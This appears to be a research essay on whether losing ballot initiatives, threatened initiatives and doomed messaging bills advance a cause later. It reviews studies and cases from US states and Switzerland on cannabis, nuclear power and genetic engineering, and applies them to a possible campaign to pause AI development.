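Some American legislatures can give in completely by adopting an initiative before it reaches the ballot. Matsusaka gives two examples from Michigan, where the legislature adopted an initiative in 1987 to end public funding of abortion and another in 1990 to require parental consent for minors' abortions. The withdrawals in California show that bargains also happen, but neither kind of case shows how often legislators change a law because they fear an initiative that nobody has filed.

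In 1998, Gerber described other cases in which a threat seemed to make legislators act. She also surveyed initiative sponsors and found that businesses and other groups most often went to the ballot to show the legislature that their proposal had support, rather than to pass it. That is fairly close to the reasoning behind deliberately losing campaigns. But the survey is evidence only of what sponsors believe, and Matsusaka describes the evidence that such threats work as largely anecdotal.

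He tried to measure the effect across all 50 states. For nine issues, including the death penalty, same-sex marriage and term limits, he recorded each state's law as of 2006 and estimated what most of its residents wanted. He then fitted an equation of this form:

match = a + b₀ × available + b₁ × approved + b₂ × failed + controls

"Match" is 1 if the law agrees with majority opinion and 0 if it doesn't. "Available" is 1 if the state has initiatives, "approved" is 1 if its voters ever passed one on that issue, and "failed" is 1 if they ever rejected one. The controls include the size of the majority, education and income. Matsusaka's estimate of the threat effect is b₀, the difference between states that have initiatives but have never used one on the issue and states without initiatives. In another version, he tested whether the law was conservative, using the seven issues with a clear left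 and right side.

| | Chance that the law matches majority opinion | Chance that the law is conservative |
|---|---|---|
| State has initiatives | +9 points | +10 points |
| Further change if voters passed an initiative | +26 points | +29 points |
| Further change if voters rejected an initiative | No clear change | −31 points |

*In the right-hand column, the initiatives are conservative ones. Matsusaka treated failed liberal initiatives as having the opposite effect.*

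Passing an initiative therefore seems to matter about three times as much as the threat of one. If Gerber's first model were exactly right, the threat would account for the whole effect and no initiative would ever reach the ballot.

Neither estimate is very secure. The threat effect on majority opinion only just passes a loose statistical test, and if it were equal to the direct effect, a gap this large between the two estimates would arise by chance about 12 times in 100. Much of the evidence for the direct effect comes from term limits, which politicians have an obvious reason to oppose. When Matsusaka removed that issue, the estimate for majority opinion became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Most of the nine issues are social questions that voters already knew well. Legislators would find it much harder to guess how people would vote on a new subject like advanced AI, which could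 make threats more effective there.

Even if the 9 points are real, they are weak evidence for running a losing campaign, because Matsusaka found them in places where nobody had put the issue on the ballot. Legislators there seem to respond to what voters could do, and a group that forces a vote and loses badly shows them that most voters rejected the measure.

The bottom row of the table looks worse still for such a group. Combined with the top row, it shows that a state that rejected a conservative initiative was 21 points less likely to have a conservative law than a state with no initiatives. Matsusaka thinks legislators took the defeat as evidence for the other side and moved the law accordingly. He concludes that groups facing defeat would be "better off keeping their cards hidden."

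This conclusion goes further than the data allow. Only 5 percent of the state and issue combinations, about 20 cases, had a failed initiative. Conservatives also tend to propose initiatives where the existing law is liberal, and when they lose, the liberal law usually stays. A snapshot from 2006 would then show liberal laws in the states that rejected conservative initiatives, even if no legislator had reacted to the vote. Some of those states may have been more liberal than the surveys suggested, since about a third of the opinion estimates rested on few respondents or none. To test whether legislators moved away from the losing side, a researcher would have to compare the law just before each defeat with the law several years later.

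## How often defeated measures later become law

Two studies have followed proposals after the vote, one for five years and one for up to a century, and both found that narrowly defeated measures often pass later. Neither provides much evidence about measures that lost badly, so the evidence on those comes from individual campaigns. Some of these campaigns led to a later victory, while others seem to have discouraged politicians from taking up an issue for years.

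### Second votes on land conservation

Many American towns need voters' permission to borrow money or raise taxes, for example to buy farmland and keep developers off it. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 such votes in 1,031 municipalities between 1988 and 2012. They used a regression discontinuity to compare places where a measure barely failed with places where one barely passed. Some measures needed 60 percent or two-thirds of the vote, so the researchers calculated each margin from the threshold that applied.

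They took each vote in turn as a starting point and counted the votes that followed in the same town. Park Ridge, New Jersey, voted in 2003, 2009, 2010 and 2012, so its 2003 vote had no successor within five years, while its 2009 vote had two within three years. They then fitted an equation of this form:

later votes = β × failed + f(margin) + controls

"Failed" is 1 if the measure lost and 0 if it passed, f allows for the size of the win or loss, and β is the jump at the threshold. The controls include the town's social and economic characteristics, its state and the year.

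Over the next five years, towns that barely lost a vote held an average of 0.47 more votes than towns that barely won, and passed 0.28 more. The difference in votes held had already reached 0.3 after one year. About half of the second attempts passed.

These figures are differences between narrow losers and narrow winners, so they don't show that nearly half of the losing towns tried again and more than a quarter succeeded, as Gill and colleagues conclude. The difference would be 0.47 if losers held 0.57 further votes on average and winners held 0.1, but also if the averages were 1.07 and 0.6. The researchers note that part of the gap could come from winners who stopped asking because they had their money. They also couldn't tell whether a second vote concerned the same land.

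Narrow losers went on to pass 0.28 more measures than narrow winners over five years. Because the winners had already passed one measure, this closed only a little over a quarter of the gap.

Towns that lost by less than 10 points and tried again did about 11 points better the next time. Luck could explain much of this gain, so it may not show that losing campaigns win people over. The average measure beat its threshold by about 10 points, so a town that lost by 3 points probably had an unusually bad result and would tend to do better next time whatever its campaigners did. This effect, called regression to the mean, would also explain why towns that had narrowly won gained about 4 points at their next vote, since they too had started below average. Gill and colleagues suggest that repeated exposure might have made voters more favorable, but they couldn't separate that effect from regression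 to the mean. Towns could also choose whether to try again, and those that did may have had reason to expect a better result.

Sponsors changed their proposals less between attempts than one might expect. Only 14 percent of towns switched between taxes and borrowing. Towns that lost cut their requests by about 40 percent relative to towns that won, but this pattern was weaker among close results. Support tended to be higher when the vote was moved to the day of a presidential election, perhaps because turnout then included people who liked the idea but didn't care enough to vote in a special election.

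These results come from a favorable setting, since few people object strongly to protecting a local farm and about three-quarters of American referendums pass. In this dataset, 95 percent of results fell between 14 points below the threshold and 34 points above it. An AI ban that got 25 percent of the vote would be 25 points below a 50 percent threshold, where Gill and colleagues had almost no data.

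### State policies over a century

Zach Freitas-Groff, the economist who found that issues lose salience after a referendum, studied more controversial subjects over a much longer period. His abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), describes a dataset of more than 800 state policies that American voters have decided in close referendums since 1900. He counted a result as close if it fell within 2.5 points of the threshold, then checked whether the policy, or some version of it, was in force in later years.

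Many of the narrowly defeated policies became law in the first few years or decades after the vote, but then the rate leveled off. A century later, just under 40 percent of them were in force, compared with just under 80 percent of those that had barely passed.

A campaign that loses by one point can take some comfort from the 40 percent, but a narrow defeat still makes a policy much less likely to be law decades later. According to Stanford IRiSS, a social science institute, the share of policies in force was about 40 percentage points lower among those that narrowly failed than among those that narrowly passed after 20 years, and the gap was still about 40 points after 100. The two groups had almost the same support on the day of the vote, so they should have ended up with similar shares in force if legislators and later voters had kept adjusting the law to suit public opinion.

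Freitas-Groff's explanation is that salience drops after a vote, so few people are interested in reopening the question. He found no sign that voters changed their minds because a policy had passed. In his online summary of the work, *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (zdgroff 2023), he adds that results lasted less well on subjects that attracted more public interest. A narrow defeat on a subject that stays in the news is therefore somewhat more likely to be reversed. That is mildly encouraging for campaigns about AI, which is unlikely to drop out of the news soon. In a smaller sample of bills in the US Congress, he found that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

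Neither study shows what would have happened with no campaign, a limitation shared by other comparisons of narrow wins and losses. Freitas-Groff roughly estimates that a winning campaign raises the chance of having the policy later by around 60 percentage points, compared with nobody pursuing it. He assumed that a win has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one. If his estimate is about right, repeated attempts explain a good part of why 40 percent of the narrowly defeated measures were eventually in force. The first defeat may have contributed only a group of people willing to try again.

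### Heavy defeats

Gill and colleagues hypothesized that the sponsors of a measure that lost by a wide margin would give up, or try a court or legislature instead, but they didn't test this. History has examples for and against it.

| Proposal | Early vote | Later vote |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for women in Switzerland | 33% (1959) | 66% (1971) |
| Legal cannabis in California | 33% (1972) | 57% (2016) |
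| Abolishing the Swiss army | 36% (1989) | 22% (2001) |
| Stricter rules for California dialysis clinics | 40% (2018) | 32% (2022) |

The first two rows show that a proposal can lose by two to one and later become law. Only men could vote when Switzerland rejected women's suffrage in 1959, and they approved it 12 years later. Californians legalized cannabis 44 years after rejecting it, and no other legalization measure reached the state ballot for the first 38 of those years. American suffrage campaigners were more persistent. Oregon's male voters rejected women's suffrage five times between 1884 and 1910 before approving it in 1912.

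The last two rows show support falling after a defeat. A health workers' union sponsored the dialysis measures and also ran one in 2020, which got 37 percent, so support fell each time the union tried again. California's rent-control campaigners also tried three times, but their support stayed about the same.

Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since people remember the defeats that preceded a famous victory and forget the rest. Changes outside the ballot campaigns also helped the proposals that recovered. By 1971, women could vote in nearly every other democracy, which made Switzerland an embarrassing exception. Support for abolishing the army, by contrast, fell after the Cold War ended and the army shrank, leaving its critics with less to complain about.

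### What a defeat does to the campaigners

Someone has to organize the second attempt, so the effect of a defeat depends partly on what it does to the people who lost. Two campaigns against the meat industry that lost in November 2024 have given an unusually frank account of this. A Denver measure to close the city's only slaughterhouse, the country's largest for lamb, got 36 percent of the vote. A measure in Sonoma County, California, to ban large factory farms, which would have closed 21 of them, got about 15 percent. Denver voters also rejected a ban on fur sales that its sponsors had expected to pass easily.

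Animal Charity Evaluators' *Lessons from a New Wave of Pro-Animal Ballot Initiatives* is a guest post by Aidan Kankyoku, a leader of Pro-Animal Future, the group behind both Denver measures. Kankyoku defends the campaigns as "losing forward", meaning that a defeat can bring a later victory closer. The organizers believed this from the start, but they also wanted a real chance of winning, and the results were worse than they expected. Their experience is therefore a fair guide to how a long-shot campaign might affect a small organization, though volunteers who know from the start that they will lose may react differently.

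Kankyoku had little trouble finding volunteers but kept few of them. Nearly 200 local people worked on the campaigns over 18 months and collected 32,000 signatures without paid help. The group had hoped they would become the core of a statewide campaign, which would need ten times as many signatures. Afterwards about a dozen experienced leaders remained, and the group expected to rebuild the rest almost from scratch. Volunteers had left at about the same rate as in its earlier campaigns, so the defeat may not have driven them away. Still, the group's founders had previously interviewed animal rights organizers about burnout and concluded that the main cause was probably the organizers' doubt about whether their work made any difference. Campaigners who plan to lose will have to deal with that doubt from the start.

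The organizers learned about local politics mostly from their mistakes. They had thought that a ballot measure would let them bypass politicians, and they neglected to contact the city council. Their opponents spent over $2 million, including more than $600,000 on lobbyists, while the organizers had a budget of about $300,000. Six weeks before the election, the central committee of Denver's Democratic Party voted 207 to 12 to oppose the slaughterhouse ban. A lobbyist later told the group that the party's endorsement could swing such a vote by at least 20 points. That is one person's guess, and lobbyists have an interest in making endorsements sound valuable, but the Swiss study of narrowly elected legislators also found that cues from politicians matter.

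Kankyoku admits that the campaign also made enemies on the city council, in the Democratic Party and in the local press. In Portland, Oregon, the same group instead sent a questionnaire to city council candidates and offered volunteers and donations to those who responded enthusiastically. Five of the 12 people elected had its endorsement and had committed to supporting policies such as bans on fur and foie gras. Some of them would surely have won anyway, but the result suggests what a group gives up when it spends its time on a losing initiative.

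Kankyoku also argues that the Denver campaign expanded the cause's support from the 5 to 10 percent of people who are vegan or vegetarian to the 36 percent who voted yes. Those figures measure different things, since many people who eat meat also dislike slaughterhouses. Without a poll from before the campaign, the 36 percent can't show that anybody changed their mind.

The group next picked a far easier target. In November 2026, voters in Denver and Washington, D.C., banned the sale of foie gras from force-fed birds. *DC and Denver Voters Ban Foie Gras* (Roth, 2026) quotes an animal welfare group's figures, which put support at 67.4 percent in Denver and 73.2 percent in Washington. *Denver Voters Back Foie Gras Ban by 36 Points* (The Denver Focal, 2026) reports that fewer than 20 Denver restaurants served the dish. The ban was therefore a much smaller request than closing a slaughterhouse,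 and it doesn't count as a reversal of the 2024 result.

Denver's support for the ban shows that the defeats hadn't ruined the organization or turned the city's voters against everything it proposed. It is less clear whether the defeats helped. Washington's voters supported the ban even more strongly, though the group had never lost a vote there. The comparison is crude, because Washington is more liberal than Denver and the organizers could have applied their experience in both cities. But it gives no sign that Denver's voters needed a losing campaign to prepare them.

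Losing sides usually promise to try again. In November 2026, Californians rejected a one-time tax on billionaires sponsored by the union that ran the dialysis campaigns. Two weeks later, Rathke (2026) reported in *Initiatives Still Work, just not Always* that nobody was giving up for good. Rathke founded ACORN, the group behind Florida's minimum-wage initiative, and still considers ballot measures a good way to organize people.

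Such promises are more believable from a union, which collects dues whether it wins or loses, than from a committee that has to find new donors each time. The AIDS Healthcare Foundation, which paid for California's rent-control campaigns, also had its own income. A group formed only to run one losing initiative may have nobody left to run a second.

### Cannabis in Colorado

Kankyoku's main historical model is cannabis legalization. In this account, decades of defeated measures kept the issue in national politics and helped change public opinion, until voters began to approve legalization in 2012.

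Marijuana legalization in Colorado best fits the pattern of a defeated measure later becoming law. In 2006 a group called SAFER, led by the activist Mason Tvert, sponsored Amendment 44, which would have let adults possess up to an ounce of marijuana. It got 41 percent of the vote. Six years later Tvert helped run the campaign for Amendment 64, which went further by also allowing shops to sell marijuana. It passed with 55 percent, and Colorado and Washington became the first states to legalize recreational use.

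Some of the same people came back with a bolder measure and did 14 points better, but support for legalization was rising across the country. Gallup found 36 percent of Americans in favor in 2005 and 48 percent in 2012. If opinion in Colorado rose by the same 12 points, the 2006 campaign could explain only the remaining 2, and other factors could explain those too. The 2012 vote coincided with a presidential election, which brings out more young people. Amendment 64 promised the first $40 million a year from a new tax to school construction. Colorado had also begun licensing medical cannabis shops in 2010, so voters had some idea what legal sales would look like.

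Washington state voters approved recreational cannabis with 56 percent of the vote in 2012, the first time they faced a statewide measure on it, so an earlier defeat evidently wasn't necessary.

None of this rules out a national effect. If campaigns in Colorado, Nevada, California and elsewhere each persuaded a few people in other states, together they could have caused part of the national rise in support that makes each campaign look unimportant. Comparing one state with another would miss this effect because support would rise in both. The 2006 campaign may also have given Tvert and his colleagues practice that helped them in 2012, even if Amendment 44 changed no votes.

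### The voting system and the republic

On May 5, 2011, British voters rejected, by 68 percent to 32, a proposal to elect Parliament by the alternative vote, under which people rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The Liberal Democrats had obtained the referendum in their deal to form a coalition government with the Conservatives. Their leader, Nick Clegg, had earlier called the alternative vote "a miserable little compromise", and most of the party preferred proportional representation, which matches each party's seats to its share of the vote.

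The defeat set reformers back beyond the loss of the compromise itself. Prime Minister David Cameron said the result settled the question. Ten years later, in 2021, another Conservative government cited the referendum to justify scrapping the supplementary vote, a different system used to elect mayors in England. Parliament scrapped it in 2022, though in 2025 Labour introduced a bill to bring it back. All four British general elections since the referendum have used the old rules.

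Public opinion recovered much faster than the parties' interest in the subject. The British Social Attitudes survey found 27 percent in favor of changing the voting system in 2011 and 51 percent in 2021. Any harm the defeat did to public support didn't last. But British voters can't force a referendum, so they depended on politicians who had won under the existing system to call another one.

Australia's vote on becoming a republic was closer. In November 1999, 45 percent voted to replace the Queen with a president chosen by parliament. Polls had found more support for a republic in general, but many republicans wanted to elect the president themselves, and some of them campaigned against the proposal. Australia hasn't voted on the question since. Anthony Albanese, a republican, appointed an assistant minister for the republic when he became prime minister in 2022. He dropped the post two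 years later, and in 2025 he ruled out holding a vote while he was in office.

The Australian republic got a larger share of the vote than Colorado's 2006 cannabis measure, so the size of the defeat can't explain why only the cannabis measure returned to the ballot. A more likely reason is that Colorado's activists could collect signatures for another vote, while in Australia only parliament can propose a change to the constitution. A group that plans to lose a vote and build on the defeat would do better where citizens can put measures on the ballot themselves. If it needs a government to call a national referendum, it may get only one chance in a generation.

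Even these two defeats may have done less to keep reform off the agenda than it appears. Britain's largest parties had avoided voting reform long before 2011. Labour promised a referendum on the voting system in 1997 and then governed for 13 years without holding one. Australian governments have good reason to avoid constitutional votes of any kind, since voters have approved only 8 of the 45 amendments put to them. They might have left the republic alone even without the 1999 defeat.

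## Votes to halt nuclear power and genetic engineering

Campaigners in California and Switzerland lost most of their votes against nuclear power and genetic engineering, yet both places adopted moratoriums. These cases offer a campaign to pause AI some encouragement, though the defeats may not have caused the moratoriums. Legislators made or promised nearly all of their concessions before the campaigns lost, and the campaigners' later victories mostly followed an accident or were for a milder proposal.

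### Proposition 15

In 1976 California had three working nuclear plants and four under construction, and 24 more were in planning, according to *Special Report*, an article published before that year's vote. Proposition 15, an initiative on the June ballot, would have given the industry two deadlines. The official summary, *Nuclear Power Plants*, describes them:

- After one year, the state would ban new plants and hold existing ones to 60 percent of their licensed power, unless accident victims were assured of full compensation. Federal law capped what operators had to pay.
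- After five years, existing plants would have to cut their power by 10 percent a year, unless two-thirds of the legislature agreed that their safety and waste systems worked.

Opponents called the measure the "Shutdown Initiative". According to the campaign pamphlet *Nuclear Power* (Brown, FitzGerald and colleagues, 1976), the measure was meant to make the spread of reactors more gradual and to put pressure on the industry to settle open doubts about safety. Supporters wanted to win, but a milder law could also serve those aims.

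On June 8, voters rejected the measure by about two to one. *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative*, a post-election study, reports that the measure lost more heavily in the south of the state than in the north. *California's Proposition 15*, an article in an electricity-industry journal, partly blamed the defeat on the campaign's weak management and inconsistent messages. This explanation deserves some weight because the industry would surely have preferred to credit public trust in nuclear power.

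Shortly before the vote, the legislature passed three milder laws, which Governor Jerry Brown signed. The first barred new plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a working technology for permanently disposing of high-level nuclear waste. The second set a similar condition for plants that needed their fuel reprocessed, and required the commission to check that each new plant would have enough temporary storage for its spent fuel. The third ordered a study of building reactors underground.

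The initiative very probably prompted these laws. The state assembly committee behind them had held long hearings on Proposition 15 and subtitled its report "A Policy Analysis of Proposition 15 and Its Alternatives". The laws resembled a Swiss indirect counter-proposal. They passed before the vote, so the defeat can't have caused them, though they may have made it worse.

### How the waste condition stopped new plants

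The new laws left existing plants alone but effectively banned new ones, because nobody in California could meet the waste condition. Only the federal government could approve a disposal technology, and it still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from commercial reactors.

The energy commission concluded in 1978 that no approved technology existed. San Diego's electric utility wanted an exemption for Sundesert, a planned desert plant, but gave up when the legislature refused. Forty years after the laws passed, the conditions were still in force. Ballotpedia's *California Nuclear Power Initiative (2016)* describes an attempt to extend them to Diablo Canyon, by then the state's only working nuclear plant.

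It is harder to say how many reactors the laws prevented. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1975 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about three decades. Construction costs had risen sharply, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than the utilities had expected. They would probably have cancelled most of the 24 plants planned for California even without the laws. When the US Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983, the New York Times ran the headline "Little Effect Seen From Reactor Ban" (cited in *States in Energy Regulation*, 1983).

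Legislatures in other states also passed this kind of law without an initiative. Wisconsin adopted a similar waste condition in 1983 and Kentucky in 1984, and neither state lets citizens put laws on the statewide ballot. But both acted after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and they could copy a California law that had already been tested in court. Proposition 15 may have brought California's moratorium forward by several years and, indirectly, given other states a model.

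### What the Supreme Court allowed

The utility Pacific Gas & Electric argued that California had no right to block nuclear plants, because the federal Atomic Energy Act put reactors under federal control. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the waste condition in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983). Tarlock (1983), in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, reports that the unanimous decision surprised many observers. In its other two nuclear cases that term, the Court had sided with the industry and its federal regulator.

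The justices held that only the federal government could regulate radiation safety, but that states kept their traditional power to decide whether they needed a power plant and whether it made economic sense. California said its concern was economic, since a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers paying for a useless plant. The Court accepted this explanation without looking into legislators' private motives. It declined to judge the temporary-storage rule, which the commission hadn't yet applied to any plant.

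A moratorium adopted for safety reasons would have been invalid. *Pacific Gas and Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development*, a law journal article, argues that even a ban adopted for economic reasons may interfere with a substantial federal interest.

Proposition 15 would have had more trouble in court, because it required legislators to judge whether reactors were safe. Two months after the vote, the legal article *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* warned that the whole fight might depend on whether such measures were legal. The campaign may therefore have got a more durable law by losing than it would have by winning.

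### Second attempts in other states

Campaigners in about 20 other states were working on similar measures when Proposition 15 failed. Six states voted on such measures that November, and voters rejected all of them. Arizona's initiative would have required legislative approval for new nuclear plants (Ballotpedia's *Arizona Proposition 200, Legislative Approval of Nuclear Facilities Initiative (1976)*).

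Voters in two of the six states soon changed their minds. Montana voters passed strict conditions on nuclear plants in 1978. Oregon's measure got about 42 percent of the vote in 1976, but a new one passed with 53 percent in 1980. It barred new plants until the federal government licensed a waste repository, and then required voters to approve each plant. The Three Mile Island accident could easily explain Oregon's change, but not Montana's, which came four months earlier.

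Sacramento County voters rejected Proposition 15 by 60 to 40 percent. In 1989, 53 percent of voters in the area's public utility district chose to close Rancho Seco, the local nuclear plant. Between the two votes, there were accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and Rancho Seco itself had years of breakdowns and rising bills. These events could explain the vote to close the plant even if Proposition 15 had no lasting influence.

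### Swiss votes on nuclear power

Swiss campaigners had more chances to try again. On Rohner's scale, which covers initiatives up to 2010, the defeated initiatives below are at level 2 if a milder change took effect and level 1 if no change did.

| Vote | What the initiative proposed | Yes vote | Rohner's level | Milder alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1979 | Let people living near a planned plant veto it | 48.8% | 2 | Revised atomic law, October 1978 |
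| September 1984 | Build no further plants | 45.0% | 1 | None |
| September 1984 | Save energy and avoid new large power plants | 45.8% | 1 | None |
| September 1990 | Approve no new plants for ten years | 54.5% | 5 | Energy article, October 1989 |
| September 1990 | Phase out nuclear power | 47.1% | 2 | Energy article, October 1989 |
| May 2003 | Extend the moratorium by ten years | 41.6% | 2 | Nuclear Energy Act, March 2003 |
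| May 2003 | Phase out nuclear power | 33.7% | 2 | Nuclear Energy Act, March 2003 |
| November 2016 | Close each reactor after 45 years | 45.8% | Not rated | Energy Act, September 2016 |

*The dates in the last column are those on which parliament adopted the alternative.*

In every case where parliament offered an alternative, it did so before the vote. The 1978 law required new plants to have parliament's approval and proof that the country needed the power. Voters confirmed it in May 1979 with 69 percent in favor. Parliament was under pressure from protests as well as the initiative. In 1975 thousands of protesters had occupied the site of a planned plant at Kaiseraugst, near Basel.

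The 1979 initiative got 49 percent of the vote less than six weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, and it might well have passed if the vote had been held in April.

The two initiatives of 1984 achieved nothing, although 45 percent of the vote was a respectable result. Switzerland's newest reactor, at Leibstadt, started commercial operation three months after the vote.

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 is the most obvious reason why the 1990 votes went differently. Campaigners filed both the moratorium and the phase-out initiatives the following year. But the moratorium was also more moderate than the permanent halt proposed in 1984. Moderation clearly helped, since voters gave the moratorium 7 points more than the phase-out on the same day in 1990. Opinion had probably shifted as well, because the phase-out would have closed working plants and still did 2 points better than the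 1984 proposal to stop building new ones.

The phase-out may also have made the moratorium look reasonable by comparison. If so, that didn't work in 2003, when campaigners again paired a moratorium with a phase-out. The gap between their vote shares was almost the same as in 1990, but both shares were about 13 points lower. Chernobyl was 17 years in the past, and the old moratorium had expired in 2000 with no sign that utilities were about to build reactors.

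The earlier defeats may have given campaigners experience and a list of supporters. But after Chernobyl, a country could turn against nuclear power without losing a vote first. Italians voted against it by large majorities in 1987, in their first national vote on the subject.

The 1990 moratorium also had limited practical effect. The five existing reactors kept running, Parliament had already agreed to abandon the planned Kaiseraugst plant and compensate its owners, and nobody was close to building another plant.

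Utilities applied to build three new reactors in 2008. The government suspended the applications within days of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, and decided that May to phase out nuclear power gradually. Eight years after voters refused to extend the moratorium, the government wanted a permanent one. The accident in Japan explains this far better than the defeats of 2003 do. In 2016 voters rejected the Green Party's faster timetable, but the next year 58 percent approved an energy law that banned new plants. That ban may not last, since the government proposed lifting it in 2025 in response to an initiative by supporters of nuclear power.

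### Swiss votes on genetic engineering

The first Swiss initiative on gene technology dealt only with its use in humans and with reproductive medicine. Its sponsors withdrew it in favor of a direct counter-proposal, which 74 percent of voters accepted in 1992. Rohner puts the initiative at level 4, just below complete success.

In October 1993, the Swiss Working Group on Gene Technology, a coalition of critics, filed the much more radical "gene protection" initiative. It would have banned genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms into the environment, and patents on modified plants and animals. Drug companies opposed it, and researchers who feared for their work marched through the streets. On June 7, 1998, only 33 percent of voters supported it.

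Rohner still puts it at level 2. In the "Gen-Lex" motion, passed before the vote, parliament had told the government to tighten the existing rules. The resulting Gene Technology Act dates from March 2003, almost five years after the defeat. It set conditions for releasing modified organisms, made those responsible liable for damage, and restricted modified vertebrates mostly to research and medicine.

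This is the best example in either country of a concession that lasted after a heavy defeat. The authorities promised stricter rules while they still had a vote to win, and could have dropped the matter afterwards. But they had other reasons to keep the promise. Switzerland had hundreds of cases of mad cow disease in the 1990s, which made people nervous about industrial food. The European Union also tightened its rules on genetically modified organisms in 2001, and Swiss farmers and food companies sell much of their produce there.

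Parliament rejected a moratorium on genetically modified crops while writing the Act. Farming, consumer and environmental groups then launched a popular initiative for one. In November 2005, 56 percent of voters and every canton accepted a five-year ban on growing modified crops and keeping modified animals on farms. Rohner puts the initiative at level 5. Parliament has extended the moratorium several times since.

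The gain of 22 points in seven years can't be credited to persistence alone, because the campaigners had changed what they were asking for. The 2005 initiative did not restrict medicine or research, so scientists had less to lose, and many farmers now supported the ban instead of worrying about it. Nobody had to give anything up, because no Swiss farmer was growing modified crops commercially.

Across these votes, the size of the defeat doesn't predict which campaigns won a concession. Proposition 15, the gene protection initiative and the 2003 phase-out each got about a third of the vote and drew a milder law. The Swiss initiatives of 1984 did over ten points better and won no concession. Legislators had to choose their response before they knew the result, which is another reason for sponsors not to announce that they expect to lose.

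### What is different about AI

A nuclear plant takes years to build, can't move, and needs permission at every stage, so California could stop the Sundesert plant permanently. But a company that can't train an AI model in California can train it in Texas and still sell it to Californians. A ban on building data centers is closer to the nuclear case, but it limits AI development only if companies can't build enough elsewhere.

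Switzerland could also import what it chose not to produce, since its utilities owned shares of the output of French reactors and its supermarkets could buy food from anywhere. A national moratorium gave people who opposed a new reactor near Basel most of what they wanted, even though some French plants stood close to the border. But someone who fears losing control of an advanced AI system has to worry about it wherever it is built. Opponents of an AI pause can also argue that foreign rivals will move ahead, which is a stronger objection than it was for reactors that served local customers.

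A pause on AI may be useless if it comes a decade after the first defeat at the ballot. Eleven years passed between the first Swiss nuclear vote and the moratorium. The gene protection initiative took more than four years to reach the ballot, and the law linked to it took almost five more. But California's legislature acted within months of the initiative qualifying, so such long delays aren't inevitable.

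Legislators and voters could also adopt the moratoriums with little disruption, because utilities were losing interest in reactors and Swiss farmers weren't growing modified crops. AI companies are expanding as fast as they can and would fight a halt much harder.

California's waste condition may be the most useful model, because it sounded moderate but stopped new plants completely. An AI version might forbid training more powerful systems until a federal agency approved a proven way to control them. Anyone can check whether the country has a nuclear waste repository, but experts disagree about what would prove that an AI system is under control, so an agency under pressure from the industry could declare the condition met.

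## Bills introduced with no chance of passing

A member of Congress who wants a moratorium can introduce a bill. Members introduce about 10,000 bills in a typical two-year Congress, and only about 300 become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. Since most bills fail, a messaging bill is unusual only because its sponsor knows from the start that it will fail.

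Text from failed bills often ends up in later laws. But most of the evidence comes from bills that their sponsors were trying to pass, and a bill designed to attract attention may be a poor way to get text into law.

### What sponsors gain from a doomed bill

In 1974 the political scientist David Mayhew argued that members of Congress care more about taking popular positions than about changing policy. A law's effects are distant and uncertain, but voters can approve of a position immediately. A bill to ban something states a position more clearly than a speech does.

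Even without a vote, a bill can also help campaigners prepare for a later attempt. Its sponsor has to turn a slogan into definitions and penalties, and critics will point out the flaws. Other members can cosponsor it, which gives campaigners a public list of supporters.

A bill's opponents may want a vote on it because a vote puts legislators on the record. In February 2019 Democrats introduced the Green New Deal, a resolution calling for a vast program of climate and economic policy. As Gray and Jenkins (2022) recount in *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes*, Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate leader, brought it up to force Democrats to take a position on it. No senator voted for it, and most Democrats voted "present".

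Voters pay little attention to many messaging bills, some of which deal with subjects as obscure as farm dust. Gelman (2017), in *Rewarding Dysfunction*, argues that the most reliable audience for these bills is interest groups. The study covers 270 "dead on arrival" bills that majority leaders brought to the floor of the House or Senate between 2003 and 2012. A bill qualified if it had no chance of becoming law under the government of the time, even if attached to another bill, and politicians and observers knew this.

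Gelman looked for bills with no chance of passing in campaign advertisements and in scorecards, which interest groups publish to rate politicians by their votes. Friendly groups used these bills to praise members more often than hostile groups used them to attack members. Members also gained more politically from these bills than from bills that could pass.

A group that wants legislators to support an AI ban could therefore publish its own scorecard. But the majority leaders, who control what reaches the floor, backed all of Gelman's bills. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act may never get a vote. If it doesn't, a group could rate members only on whether they cosponsored it.

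### Voting when the law might change

A vote on a hopeless bill would be more useful to campaigners if it predicted how members would vote on one that could become law. Gray and Jenkins tested something close to this with votes from the Obama presidency. From 1,737 votes on final passage, they picked out 582 that could credibly have changed the law, judging only by what people knew beforehand. For example, when Republicans held the House and Democrats held the Senate, a House bill that reached the Senate counted if at least 20 House Democrats had voted for it. Bills that Congress has to pass, such as spending bills, always counted.

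Gray and Jenkins then placed each member on a line from liberal to conservative, once using the credible votes and once using all the rest. The two sets of positions correlated at 0.97 in the House and 0.96 in the Senate. The main exception was Senate Republicans, who voted more as a bloc when a vote could not change the law than when it might. Gray and Jenkins repeated the exercise for the Eisenhower years, when both parties were more divided, and again found no dramatic differences, although those in the House were somewhat larger.

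A symbolic vote is therefore a good guide to where a member stands compared with colleagues, but a weaker guide to how that member would vote on the same bill if it could pass. If every Republican were bolder on hopeless bills by the same amount, their order wouldn't change and the correlation would still be high. The noncredible votes also include amendments and procedural motions, so they aren't a pure test of messaging bills.

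Legislators sometimes vote for a symbolic bill that they wouldn't pass if it could become law. During Obama's last six years, the Republican House voted about once every six weeks to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010, knowing that he would veto any repeal. In 2017 Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency, but the House was unwilling to pass the sweeping repeal it had passed the year before. The party settled for abolishing the law's tax on people without insurance. Legislators who vote for an AI ban that can't pass might likewise want something much milder once a ban could pass.

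### Doomed bills that later passed

Some messaging bills become law. Gelman's book *Losing to Win* follows such bills over time, and Good Authority's *House Democrats are sending dead on arrival bills to the Senate* summarizes its findings from a list of 226. Party leaders use these bills to settle disagreements among their own members and to win over allied groups. When the party later controls Congress and the presidency, it already has a text that its members accept.

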